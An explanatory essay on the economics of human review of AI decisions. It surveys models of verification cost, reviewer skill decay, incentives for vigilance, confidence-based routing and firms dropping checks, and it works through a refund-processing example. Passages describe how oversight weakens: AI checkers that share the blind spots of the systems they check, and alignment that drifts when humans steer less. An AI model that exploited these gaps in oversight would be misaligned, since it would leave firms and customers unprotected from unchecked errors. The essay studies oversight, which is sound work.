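| 1 | 50% | the same | 1 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.02 times | 0.01 |

The review share rises only when σ is below one, and in that range the number of checks rises too. Weak-link models therefore support the first step of the cost-share argument but contradict the last. A rising share is a sign that buyers can't easily do without human reviewers. If they could, the share they spend on review would fall as AI decisions got cheaper.

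The last column shows that coverage falls from 100% to 10% at σ = 0.5, because the company buys 82% more checks but 18 times as many AI decisions. Weak links therefore protect reviewers' jobs but leave most decisions about customers unchecked.

It is also doubtful that σ is below one for refunds. A car without brakes is worth little, however good its engine, but an unchecked refund still reaches the customer and is correct 98% of the time. Checking is strictly a weak link when a law, a contract or a buyer requires it before the decision can be used. The evidence for a low σ comes from much broader categories. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labor, which is weak evidence about substitution between a clerk and a refund program.

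In the model, a machine and a person are perfect substitutes within each task, and the firm switches to the machine when it becomes cheaper per unit of work. A weak-link task still has to be done, but a machine can do it. If software could check refunds as well as the clerk for less than $1.50, the company would use it instead of her.

Jones and Tonetti simulate three futures that differ in the share of tasks people keep. If people always keep 3% of tasks, labor's share of income eventually rises to 100%, and growth slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. If machines can do everything, capital's share goes to 100% and growth explodes. In the middle case, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and capital keeps about 37% of income. Human review's share of cost behaves like labor's share in the first case only if checking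 AI is among the tasks that machines never take over. Their examples of such tasks include sitting with a confused dementia patient, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class, but none involves checking a machine's output.

The results are also sensitive to σ. If machines did a third of the economy's work with infinite productivity, output would rise by 14% at σ = 0.25, 50% at σ = 0.5, and 238% at σ = 0.75. The inputs are uncertain too. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated, and they describe this as the weak link in their results. In their January 2026 version, machines' productivity had grown at least five percentage points a year faster than people's, but they reduced that to at least three in the March version.

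Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to the weak-links assumption. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) takes the optimists' side. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the fastest of the scenarios, mainly because he expects automation to come sooner. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that people must still decide which hypothesis to test, and that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. A critic who expects machines to take over the remaining tasks soon can accept all the claims about σ and still expect machines to replace the clerk.

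### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu model checking directly. Catalini and colleagues line up all tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate and give each task, i, two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × feedback time / S

K combines computing power with the knowledge available to train AI, so the cost to automate falls as K grows. As before, w is the wage. The feedback time is how long a mistake takes to show, which is milliseconds for a program that fails to compile and years for a venture capital investment. S is the verifier's experience, which lets an expert judge an outcome without waiting for it.

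The cost to verify corresponds to the review cost r, but it covers more than the time a reviewer spends reading. Catalini and colleagues argue that a verifier remains responsible until the outcome is known, which is why feedback time matters and why a loan that takes ten minutes to read can be very expensive to verify. The refund formulas count this exposure in the firm's loss, b × L, rather than in r. Their cost to verify is therefore closer to the price of a guarantee than to a wage bill, and a tool that only helps people read faster would lower it less than the refund example suggests.

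A firm automates a task when the cost to automate is below the wage w, and people can afford to verify it when the cost to verify is below a budget, B. The two conditions divide tasks into four zones:

- **Safe Industrial Zone:** cheap to automate and affordable to verify.
- **Runaway Risk Zone:** cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.
- **Human Artisan Zone:** too expensive to automate but affordable to verify.
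- **Pure Tacit Zone:** too expensive to automate and to verify.

Suppose the refund company also considers using AI to draft supplier contracts and to approve small loans to shops. The numbers in this example are invented. A person does any of these tasks for $30, and the company will spend up to $20 to verify one. The feedback time, which is how long a mistake takes to show, is 2 days for a refund, 10 for a contract and 200 for a loan. Experience, S, is 20, and dividing the feedback time by S gives the hours of a verifier's time needed, at $30 an hour. K rises fivefold between the two dates.

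| Task | i | Cost to verify | Cost to automate, K = 0.01 | Zone | Cost to automate, K = 0.05 | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.2 | $3 | $20 | Safe Industrial | $4 | Safe Industrial |
| Contract | 0.5 | $15 | $50 | Human Artisan | $10 | Safe Industrial |
| Loan | 0.9 | $300 | $90 | Pure Tacit | $18 | Runaway Risk |

Catalini and colleagues use shares of tasks to summarise such a table. Here, the share that machines can do cheaply rises from one third to all of them, while the share that people can afford to verify stays at two thirds. The first share minus the second, which they call the measurability gap, goes from minus one third to plus one third. The verifiable share, meaning the tasks that machines can do cheaply and people can afford to verify, doubles from one third to two thirds.

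The company now approves loans without verification because verifying one costs $300 and the budget is $20. Verification was just as unaffordable when automation was expensive, and cheaper computation only made it worthwhile to automate the task. If K rose another thousandfold, every zone would stay the same, because the cost to verify doesn't depend on K. Cheaper automation can move a task from the Pure Tacit Zone into the Runaway Risk Zone, but never from the Safe Industrial Zone. No task lost its verifier, and the contracts gained one, since a person now checks what the AI drafts.

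The share of automated tasks that people check still fell, from one in one to two in three. As the previous section explained, this share also falls when some decisions are too small to review, but the loan goes unchecked because its consequences take so long to appear. The company could make it feasible to check the loan again by raising its budget above $300 or by finding a way to spot bad loans within 13 days.

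The review share plays no role in these conditions, and neither does competition. In the reduced version of the model, Catalini and colleagues take the wage and the budget as given, so firms don't undercut each other or lose customers. They also sketch an extension in which firms choose the budget, which rises with their liability for unverified work and with the number of AI agents they deploy, since more agents mean more exposure. A firm that expands because AI got cheaper would therefore spend more on verification, contrary to the cost-share argument, as long as it pays for its failures. If liability approaches zero, the budget falls to the minimum.

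### How the supply of reviewers can shrink

Cheaper automation can remove existing checks in this model, but it does so through the training of reviewers. Experience grows with the time people spend on routine work and on simulated practice, and it fades at a rate δ. It settles where the two balance:

long-run experience = (routine work + simulated practice) / δ

If experience fades by 2% a month and people spend 40% of their time on routine work, with no simulated practice, experience settles at 0.4 / 0.02 = 20, the figure in the example above. Suppose AI then does half of the routine work. Experience gradually falls towards 10, and the cost to verify a contract rises from $15 towards $30. After about 35 months, experience falls below 15 and the cost exceeds the $20 budget. From then on, the company uses contracts that nobody has verified. The refund check would cost $6, and people would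 still do it. To keep the contracts verified, people would have to spend at least 10% of their time on simulated practice.

Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". It is their best argument that cheap AI ends human review, but it rests on two assumptions they don't test. The first is that automation reduces the routine work people do, which may not hold if cheaper decisions create enough new work around them. The second is that routine work is what makes a good verifier. Early labor-market estimates are consistent with the first assumption, but they don't measure how well anyone can check an AI's work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated in 2025 that employment of early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to others, while employment of experienced workers held steady. Their August 2026 update puts the gap for 22- to 25-year-olds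 at 19%.

Another mechanism is the "verification cost disease", in which experts' wages rise faster than their speed. Catalini and colleagues model the wage as proportional to experience, S, raised to a power ζ greater than one. At ζ = 1.5, a verifier with twice the experience needs half the time but costs 2.8 times as much an hour. The cost of the contract check would rise from $15 to about $21, just over the budget.

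This clashes with the Missing Junior Loop, in which verification becomes unaffordable as experience falls, because with ζ above one a fall in experience makes verification cheaper. Both effects could occur together if the expert's wage depended on the scarcity of experts instead of each expert's experience. Catalini and colleagues describe the wage this way in their discussion, but their formula makes it depend only on experience. Until a model explicitly includes the supply of experts, the direction of the combined effect is uncertain.

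Experts may also hasten their own replacement, because their corrections, labels and audit notes are training data. Catalini and colleagues argue that individual experts will sell this knowledge even though doing so lowers the future value of their work, because they can't coordinate to withhold it. Under this "Codifier's Curse", the refund clerk's record of overturned decisions would gradually train the AI to work without her. Human involvement would fall with no loss of accuracy, provided the AI had learned what she knew.

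In one extension, the firm can choose between a human verifier and an AI one, whose cost also falls as K grows. If an AI check costs 0.1 / K, it costs $10 at the first date in the table, more than the $3 human check of a refund. At the second date it costs $2, less than the human check on all three tasks, including the $300 loan. In this case, cheaper computation alone removes the person, as the cost-share argument predicts, and every task looks affordable to verify.

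Catalini and colleagues call this false confidence, because a checker built like the system it checks will tend to miss the same mistakes. In the refund formulas, this means the detection probability d is low for the errors that actually occur. Their model represents the effect with a multiplier, which they assume is much larger than one but don't estimate. If AI checkers mostly missed different mistakes from the AI they check, the person would still leave, but the harm would be smaller.

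In the model by Catalini and colleagues, the error rate also depends on checking, whereas the refund example held it constant. They give AI systems an alignment score between 0 and 1, which human steering raises and the measurability gap erodes. With a gap of one third and a drift sensitivity of one, the score settles at 0.60 if people spend half their time steering and verifying, and at 0.23 if they spend a tenth. A firm that drops review would then face more errors later than when it made the decision. The formula is a modeling choice and the plotted values are illustrative, so the model shows how the feedback could work, not how strong it is.

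Unlike weak links, the paper's production function keeps verification's share of labor income constant in a competitive market. It combines human steering and verification with measurable work at an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. As AI makes measurable work abundant, an hour of verification becomes more valuable, but its share stays the same, like the 50% in the third row of the first table. The paper uses this form because it is tractable. Its verification bottleneck therefore comes from the budget and the supply of experience, not from a rising share of cost.

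### Firms that leave the checking to others

A firm may also skip a check that it wants everyone to make. Hila (2026) uses game theory to study this problem in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*. People who use AI choose among five strategies, ranging from adopting a conclusion only after reconstructing the reasoning behind it to accepting whatever the AI produces. They switch strategies as their trust, the errors they notice and the burden of checking change.

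Hila treats the choice between checking and delegating, at the level of society, as a prisoner's dilemma. Each user does best by delegating while others check and worst by checking while others delegate, yet everyone prefers everyone checking to no one checking. Hila states this ranking without deriving it from costs. The refund example shows when it holds. Suppose two refund firms each bear 40% of the loss from their own errors, and the other 60% falls on the rival, for instance because a wrongly refused refund puts shoppers off automated refunds everywhere. A check costs $1.50 and prevents $2.80 of harm. The table gives one firm's gain per claim, compared with neither firm checking.

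| | The rival checks | The rival doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm checks** | $1.30 | −$0.38 |
| **The firm doesn't check** | $1.68 | $0 |

The firm gains 38 cents by not checking, whatever its rival does, so neither firm checks and each forgoes the $1.30 it would gain if both checked. The dilemma exists when the review cost r lies between b × q × d × L and q × d × L, here between $1.12 and $2.80. A firm that bore more than 54% of its own losses would check regardless of its rival. If the AI's error rate fell below about 1.1%, both firms would be better off without checks, so there would be no dilemma. The machine cost is the same in all four cells, so cheaper AI doesn't create this problem or make it worse.

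Hila describes three states in which a population of users can settle, using words and not solved thresholds:

- **Delegation lock-in.** Careful users start to delegate because most others already do and checking puts them at a disadvantage. This state can break down later if nobody can tell good products from bad ones and undetected errors pile up.
- **Stratified assurance.** A persistent minority keeps checking, from temperament or because their colleagues expect it. It requires groups in which people discuss how to use AI, so that social norms restrain them.
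- **High-integrity provenance.** Institutions impose disclosure rules, audits and penalties, which change the payoffs. It requires enforcement, and Hila doubts that this would eliminate free-riding entirely.

Hila models small groups with a coordination game, in which each member wants to match what the others do. Everyone disclosing their use of AI is the best outcome, but nobody disclosing it is also stable. A team can move from nondisclosure to disclosure by talking, which would not be enough in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

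In the formula for lock-in, the benefit of delegating is the quality of the result divided by the cost of producing it, plus a gain that grows with the number of people who delegate. Past some point, quality falls as more people delegate, but the growing gain keeps them delegating. If quality is the fraction of correct refunds, 98% without a check and 99.4% with one, then at a machine cost of $1.50 the unchecked decision has about twice the quality per dollar of the checked one. At 1.5 cents, it has about a hundred times as much. Because of the division by cost, users respond to ratios, like the buyers in the CES market of the previous section, so the formula already contains the conclusion of the cost-share argument. If benefit were instead measured as value minus cost, the price of computation would not affect the comparison.

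The main objection to a pessimistic reading comes from the literature Hila draws on. Mancur Olson argued that members of large groups will let others contribute unless somebody compels them to do their part. Elinor Ostrom found that real communities often cooperate anyway, because people meet repeatedly and can reward those who reciprocate. Whether firms keep checking should therefore depend on how many there are and how visible their conduct is. Checking could last between two refund firms that publish audited error rates, but probably not among ten thousand anonymous sellers.

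### Buyers who can't see the checking

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026), a conference paper, centres on whether buyers can see what went into a product. It compares producers who put years of human learning into their work with producers who rely mainly on AI. Both may use AI tools, so they aren't the same as firms with and without a reviewer, but the same reasoning applies to any costly care that buyers can't see. The paper builds on George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars, in which buyers who can't recognise a good car won't pay for one, so the owners of good cars stop selling.

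A buyer can inspect an item at a cost c_v to find out which type of producer made it. How reliably the inspection distinguishes them is g, from 0 for no information to 1 for certainty. Cao's simplified condition for inspecting is:

g × (value of careful work − value of careless work) ≥ c_v

When the condition fails, the buyer pays every producer the average value of the work on offer. Careful producers whose costs exceed that average leave, which lowers the average and causes more to leave. Cao calls this value collapse.

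Suppose an unchecked refund decision is worth $1.00 to a shop and a checked one $3.80, because the shop would bear the whole $2.80 of harm that a check prevents. An unchecked decision costs the seller 1.5 cents and a checked one $1.515. The shop doesn't inspect decisions, because an inspection costs $1.50 and, with a reliability of 0.5, is worth only $1.40. It therefore pays $1.00 plus $2.80 times the fraction of sellers who check. If half of them check, the price is $2.40, and both kinds of seller make money. If 15% check, the price is $1.42, and the sellers who check lose about 10 cents on each claim and leave. The price then drops to $1.00, and only unchecked decisions remain. The same happens whenever fewer than about 18% of sellers check.

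In Cao's model, the cost that matters is the buyer's cost of telling sellers apart, and the review share doesn't appear. A lower machine cost helps careful sellers slightly because it reduces their costs too. At a machine cost of 15 cents, the tipping point would be 23%. Cheap AI endangers careful sellers if it attracts new sellers. When half of the sellers check, a seller who doesn't check earns $2.39 on a claim and one who does earns 89 cents, so newcomers would have good reason not to check. The model follows the producers who leave but not the ones who arrive, so it omits the most direct link between cheap computation and the outcome.

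The result also depends on the pricing rule. The price equals the average value of the work only if buyers bid against one another for it. If sellers compete on price instead, as most sellers of refund software presumably would, the price drops to 1.5 cents and the careful sellers leave, however many there were. Because buyers can't see quality, the lowest price then wins in a market that might otherwise have rewarded review.

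Cao ranks several fields by how far inspection has eroded. Doctors still review AI-written discharge summaries because mistakes can hurt patients. Lawyers check AI-drafted briefs because courts have sanctioned some who filed invented citations. Content platforms rank at the bottom, since they reward attention regardless of how a work was made. Academic publishing falls in between. A check of 300 submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR 2026 found at least 50 with fabricated citations, each missed by three to five expert reviewers. The check is good evidence that inspection fails when there is too much to inspect, but weaker evidence of the next step, since it doesn't show careful researchers leaving the field because their work earns no more than careless work.

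Cao answers the objection that experts can still recognise good work by arguing that checking one item may be feasible while checking all of them isn't worth the cost. That fits research papers, which come from thousands of authors, better than it fits a refund supplier, which the shop can judge from a sample. Auditing 1,000 of 10 million claims at $1.50 each costs $1,500, or 0.015 cents a claim averaged over all the claims. If the auditors find every error, they should see about 20 wrong decisions in that sample from an unreviewed supplier and 6 from a reviewed one. Value collapse is therefore a greater danger where there are many small, anonymous sellers than where one supplier makes millions of decisions under contract.

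Careful sellers could also show buyers that they are careful. Hila cites an argument by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom that when sellers can prove their quality, buyers will assume the worst of anyone who stays silent, so all but the worst sellers have a reason to disclose. Cao is more sceptical of voluntary disclosure and wants audits, liability or platform rules behind it, because careless producers gain from looking like everyone else. The two positions differ mainly over whether sellers can prove their quality. The Grossman and Milgrom argument would fit a logged and audited record of human checks, but not a "human-reviewed" badge on a website, which a seller who does no human review can copy for free.

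Cao concedes that replacing expensive producers may be efficient where AI output matches careful human work. For refunds, the equivalent condition is an error rate so low that a check costs more than the harm it prevents. Cao disputes the idea that careful work will survive as a luxury, as handwoven cloth did, because cloth doesn't affect the design of looms, whereas today's research shapes tomorrow's research and trains future AI. Refund decisions are more like cloth, because a shop buys them to close cases, although a clerk's corrections may help train the next system. A premium service with human checks could persist for shops with expensive returns, beside a much larger unchecked one.

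## Models in which firms choose how much to review

The refund clerk has so far spent three minutes on every claim, however accurate the AI has been. Her employer could instead have her spend one minute on each, or open only the claims that look doubtful. When firms can make these choices, how much they review depends more on the AI's error rate than on the price of computation.

### How long to check one decision

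In *Counting the Bandages*, the independent researcher Solomon Shalom Lijo treats checking as a search. If a decision contains a mistake, the reviewer takes κ minutes on average to find it, and her chance of finding it in the next minute is the same however long she has already looked. The detection probability then depends on the minutes spent, t:

d = 1 − e^(−t/κ)

With κ = 5, a five-minute check catches 63% of mistakes, ten minutes catch 86% and fifteen catch 95%.

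Lijo counts all costs in minutes of work. A mistake that the reviewer catches takes R minutes to repair, and one that she misses causes L minutes of trouble later, so each catch saves L − R minutes. Take R = 10 and L = 600, a mistake that costs ten hours to undo. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking at first saves 0.1 × 590 / 5 = 11.8 minutes for every minute spent. The return then shrinks, because the longer she has looked without success, the less likely it is that there is anything to find. She should stop when another minute saves only a minute:

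q × (L − R) / κ × e^(−t/κ) = 1

Solving for t gives the best checking time:

t = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (L − R)

The break-even error rate, q†, is 5/590, or about 0.85%. At or below this rate, even the first moment of checking saves no more than it costs, so the best checking time is zero.

| AI error rate (q) | Best checking time | Mistakes caught | Decisions that still contain a mistake |
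|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

The values in the last column barely change because, as the AI improves, the reviewer cuts her checking time by just enough to cancel the gain. Better AI therefore makes the work faster, but the result becomes more accurate only after she stops reviewing altogether.

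As with the fixed three-minute check, the machine cost doesn't enter the calculation. At a 10% error rate, dropping the check would raise a firm's cost per decision from about 18 minutes of checking, repairs and missed mistakes to 60 minutes of missed mistakes, however cheap computation became. In this model, greater accuracy gradually removes the reviewer. Each tenfold fall in the error rate shortens the check by about 11.5 minutes until it reaches zero.

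For the refund claims, the best check for the firm is shorter than the best check for society, because the firm bears only 40% of the loss. At $0.50 a minute, a $200 mistake costs as much as 400 minutes of the clerk's time, and the firm bears 160 of those minutes. If she finds 70% of mistakes in three minutes, κ is about 2.5. Leaving out repair costs, the best check for society at a 2% error rate takes 2.9 minutes, almost the same as her current three. The best check for the firm takes 37 seconds and catches 22% of mistakes. With a fixed three-minute check, the firm saved 38 cents a claim by dismissing the clerk. When it can choose the time, it gains 4 cents a claim by keeping her on 37-second checks instead of dismissing her. Coverage would still be 100%, so counting reviewed claims would not reveal the shorter checks.

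A reviewer tool lowers κ, which can either shorten or lengthen a check. In Lijo's example, a tool that halves κ cuts the best review time from 12.3 to 7.9 minutes when the AI errs 10% of the time. At a 1% error rate, it raises the best time from 50 seconds to a little over two minutes, because a search that was barely worth starting is now worthwhile. In both cases, the share of decisions that still contain a mistake halves.

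Lijo says the mathematics comes from the theory of searching for targets that Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. The paper is a preprint, and Lijo discloses substantial help from an AI system with the literature search, code and drafting. But the derivation is short enough to check by hand, so the doubts are about the assumptions. The values of 5, 10 and 600 minutes are illustrative. The model allows at most one mistake per decision, ignores false alarms and assumes the reviewer estimates the AI's error rate correctly.

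That last assumption matters a great deal. A reviewer who believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does spends about 12 fewer minutes checking each decision but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra mistakes are counted. One who believes it errs ten times as often as it does loses only about 7 minutes. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also models workers who misjudge what an AI can do, and in its model this misjudgment helps determine whether a more capable AI improves the joint result.

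### When mistakes are harder or easier to spot

Whether review declines gradually depends on the shape of the detection curve. Lijo tried two alternatives from the Weibull family, a standard set of curves for waiting times, and found that checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate.

If a reviewer has to understand a case before she can notice an error, the first minute of review finds almost nothing. Lijo models this with a curve whose shape parameter is 2, which gives a best review time of about 9.8 minutes at a 10% error rate and 5.6 minutes at 1.3%. Just below 1.3%, the best time drops straight to zero, because no short check is worth making. As its error rate fell, a firm with such cases would still spend several minutes on each review until it stopped reviewing altogether. The AI reviewers in Lijo's small experiment behaved much like this, checking either everything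 or nothing.

Now suppose most mistakes are obvious at a glance and the rest are very hard to find (a shape parameter of 0.5). The first moments of a check then catch such a large share of the mistakes that the best checking time never reaches zero as the error rate falls. At an error rate of 0.1%, it is about one second. In practice, opening a case takes longer than that, so review would still stop at some error rate, which depends on how quickly the clerk can bring up the next claim.

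Under all the curves Lijo tried, a reviewer who trusted the AI too much was never slower or more accurate than one who judged it correctly. In 11 of 12 comparisons, she was faster and let through more mistakes.

### What it costs to show that review can stop

Lijo's rule, applied earlier to refund claims, requires about 3/q† audits that find no mistakes, or 352 in this example. The rule holds because a firm that finds no mistakes in k audited decisions can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/k). At fifteen minutes each, the 352 audits would take 88 hours. They cover only one kind of task, and a firm that replaces its AI model has reason to repeat them.

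The requirement is strict because it allows no mistakes. An AI with a true error rate of 0.5% is good enough to go unchecked, but it would get through 352 audits without a mistake only 17% of the time. An AI with a rate of 0.1% would do so 70% of the time. A firm could use a larger sample and tolerate a few mistakes, but that takes more reviewing. The number of audits needed also rises with the loss from a missed mistake. If that loss is 6,000 minutes instead of 600, q† falls to 0.08% and the firm needs about 3,600 clean audits.

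A careful firm will therefore keep its reviewers for some time after the AI has become good enough to work without them, but a careless firm can stop reviewing at any time because the model doesn't require it to run the audits.

### Checking a random sample

Firms can also keep each review at three minutes and check fewer decisions. If a firm reviews a fraction f of its decisions, the average cost of review per decision is f × r, and the review share becomes f × r / (c + f × r). To hold the share at 50%, f has to equal c / r, so it must fall in proportion to the machine cost. For the refund company, that means reviewing 100% of decisions at a machine cost of $1.50, 10% at 15 cents and 1% at 1.5 cents.

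As the weak-link example showed, a growing company can review a smaller share of claims without cutting any clerks' jobs, but its customers are then much less protected. At a 2% error rate, 10 million claims contain 200,000 mistakes. A random 1% sample includes 2,000 of them, and the clerk catches 1,400. The other 198,600 reach customers. Each check still prevents $2.80 of harm on average, as it did at full coverage, so if one check is worth its cost, all of them are, and random sampling makes no sense as a way to prevent individual mistakes.

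Random sampling measures frequent errors well but can miss rare ones. Suppose an update makes the AI wrongly refuse every return from one country, which accounts for 1% of claims. The clerk checks about 270 claims a day, including two or three from that country, so by the end of the second day there is a 98% chance that she has caught at least one of these refusals. The company can then fix the fault for everybody. If the AI instead makes a ruinous error in one claim out of 100,000, a hundred occur each year, but the sample includes only one on average, and there is about an even chance that the clerk finds none all year. Sampling therefore suits losses that are small, frequent and reversible.

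### Checking the decisions most likely to be wrong

Firms can do better than reviewing a random sample if they can identify doubtful decisions. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an AI agent's stated confidence identifies them. Most of the team works at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. They had 16 AI systems audit 750 clinical cases, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence percentage. In their model, the firm accepts verdicts above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician.

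The cost of a decision is again c + f × r. When c and r are constant, the cheapest policy that meets a reliability target is the one with the fewest reviews, whatever the computation costs.

Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed if the 95% lower confidence limit on the reliability of AI and clinicians together was at least 76%. The table shows five of the 16 systems.

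| System | Accuracy without review | Cases sent to a clinician | Met the 76% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | Only by reviewing everything |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | No |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were about equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human work because its confidence was a poorer guide to its mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different confidence values across the cases, so no threshold short of full review was usable. GLM-5.2 reached an estimated 76.2%, with a lower limit of 72.5%, but with so few reviews the estimate depended almost entirely on the model's own accuracy, which was uncertain. A firm that wants less review therefore needs an AI system that is accurate and whose confidence indicates when it might be wrong.

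The share of cases that need review rises steeply with the target, and at a target of 85% every system had to send more than 90% of cases to a clinician. Two modeling choices produce much of that increase. Chatrath and colleagues had no clinicians review the cases and instead assumed that review gets 90% of them right. They also chose each threshold to beat the target by five percentage points on the first half of the cases, to allow for chance. A firm with an 85% target was therefore aiming for 90%, the most that clinicians could achieve by reviewing every case. The results at a target of 76% are less sensitive to these choices. Sonnet 5's policy would still meet the target if clinicians got only 68% of their cases right, while GPT-5.4's would need about 81%.

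The other simulation concerns the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income American households buy food. States decide who is eligible and how much they receive, but the federal government has historically paid for the benefits, so states bore little of the loss from their own mistakes. From October 2027, states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits, starting at 5% of the total. In the notation used for the refund firm, this change raises b.

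*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates three ways of checking cases before benefits are paid. In the first, a statistical model ranks households by risk, and reviewers search the riskiest cases, spending ten minutes on each part of a file, such as earned income. In the second, an AI system reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, which take reviewers five minutes each to check. In the third, which combines the two, reviewers check the flags in order of risk and then search risky cases that have no flags.

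Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, the combined method brought 26 below it, risk ranking 25 and flags alone 19. Where both the combined method and risk ranking succeeded, risk ranking cost about seven times as much at the median. Chohlas-Wood then varied the time needed to check a flag:

| Minutes per flag | Median cost of risk ranking, as a multiple of the combined method |
|---|---|
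| 2.5 | 8.0 |
| 5 | about 7 |
| 10 | 4.2 |

Even when a flag took as long to check as a whole section of a file, the combined method cost about a quarter as much, so most of the saving comes from knowing where to look rather than from reading faster. The comparison depends more on how well people search without flags. If ordinary checks succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the cost multiple falls to 2.8.

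Flags alone failed in eight jurisdictions because some mistakes leave no trace in the file. An AI can notice that a caseworker copied a wage incorrectly from a pay slip, but not that an applicant has a job nobody mentioned. In the simulation, flags alone quickly brought California under 6%, but Massachusetts ran out of detectable errors before reaching that level. Selective review always has this gap because nobody opens the cases rated safe, including those with mistakes the signal can't detect. Reviewing a small random sample of the unflagged cases would show how many such mistakes there are.

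Nobody has yet measured the rates behind these results. Chohlas-Wood did not run AI on real case files, but assumed that it would flag 80% of detectable errors, that 80% of flags would be real, and that reviewers would correct 80% of the real errors they checked. The costs include only reviewers' time. Still, reviewing was generally far cheaper than even the smallest penalty, so the states in the simulation have a strong incentive to pay for human checks. That incentive weakens once a state's error rate is safely under 6%, because greater accuracy no longer lowers its penalty.

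### Paying reviewers to stay alert

In Lijo's model, a more accurate AI makes review cheaper because each check gets shorter. But Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, found that keeping reviewers vigilant costs more as AI gets more accurate, because reviewers who almost never see a mistake have little reason to keep looking for one. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational firm may respond by delaying the better AI, dropping review and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

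Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, the reviewer chooses how much effort to make, the firm can't observe that effort, and pay depends only on whether the finished work is correct. Suppose it costs the refund clerk 30 cents' worth of effort to check a claim properly instead of clicking "approve". At a 2% error rate, a proper check raises the chance that the claim is right from 98% to 99.4%. To make that gain worth 30 cents to her, the company has to offer a bonus of about $21 per correct claim, which it pays on nearly every claim. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, the bonus has to be $214, which no firm would pay to prevent a few dollars of harm.

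Yin and colleagues show that when pay is proportional to the number of correct results, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/q. They also prove that the payment must grow under any other scheme based on accuracy alone, although the guaranteed growth is much slower, with the logarithm of 1/q. Their proof assumes a fixed number of tasks. If the company paid the clerk only for flawless batches of 100 claims, the cost would be about 40 cents a claim at a 2% error rate. If the error rate fell to 0.2%, the company could keep the cost the same by lengthening the batch to 1,000 claims. But it would have to learn of every mistake, and a clerk who worked carefully for 50 hours would still lose the bonus to bad luck 45% of the time.

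Yin and colleagues propose planting mistakes instead. The firm secretly alters a small fraction of the AI's answers and pays the reviewer a bonus for each altered answer they catch. If 5% of the clerk's claims contain a planted mistake, a bonus of about $8.60 per catch makes careful review worthwhile for the clerk. The bonuses cost the company 30 cents a claim, regardless of how often the AI errs by itself. The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, because a clerk who can recognise them will catch those and approve the rest without checking.

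These models describe a reviewer who cares only about money and effort. Professional pride and the fear of dismissal presumably keep some people careful without a bonus, and software can record whether someone opened a file. But the problem needn't be about motives at all, since skill may fade too. *The Institutional Window* (2026) restates a result by Singh and colleagues on how many cases people must work themselves to stay able to do the job without the AI. If skill grows at rate φ through handling the AI's failures and erodes at rate γ when people lean on the machine, the share is:

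γ / (φ × q + γ)

With φ ten times γ, people must work half of the cases themselves when the AI's error rate is 10%, 83% when it is 2%, and 95% when it is 0.5%. *The Institutional Window* puts the share for radiology above 90%. The share rises less steeply if checking a correct answer also teaches reviewers something, and it stops rising only if that teaches them as much as diagnosing a failure. A firm that wants reviewers who could take over from the AI therefore faces a growing bill as the AI makes fewer mistakes.

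### Does human effort grow with the work?

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that human effort keeps growing in proportion to the amount of work, however good the AI becomes. This would protect the reviewer's place. A task consists of E small decisions. A fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the AI can't predict what the person wants and has to be told. People also spend time checking results, correcting mistakes and dividing up the work, and each of these takes a fixed amount of time per decision. Total human effort, H, is then:

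H = (ν + checking + correcting + dividing) × E

Better AI shrinks the terms in brackets. In Liang's simulations, human effort per decision was 0.84 units with an ordinary agent and 0.36 with a far more capable one that fixed most of its own mistakes. But as long as any of the four terms stays above zero, twice the work takes twice the human effort. Liang concludes that effort becomes independent of the amount of work only if all four terms reach zero.

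The result depends on assuming that each decision takes a constant amount of effort and that a constant fraction of decisions need a person. Liang acknowledges that this builds the proportional growth into the model, and the simulations can't test it because they follow the same rules. Liang also notes that these assumptions would fail if an AI learned a person's wishes during a task, because it would find fewer and fewer decisions novel, and effort might then grow only with the logarithm of the work. They could also fail if automated tests and formal proofs checked results without a person.

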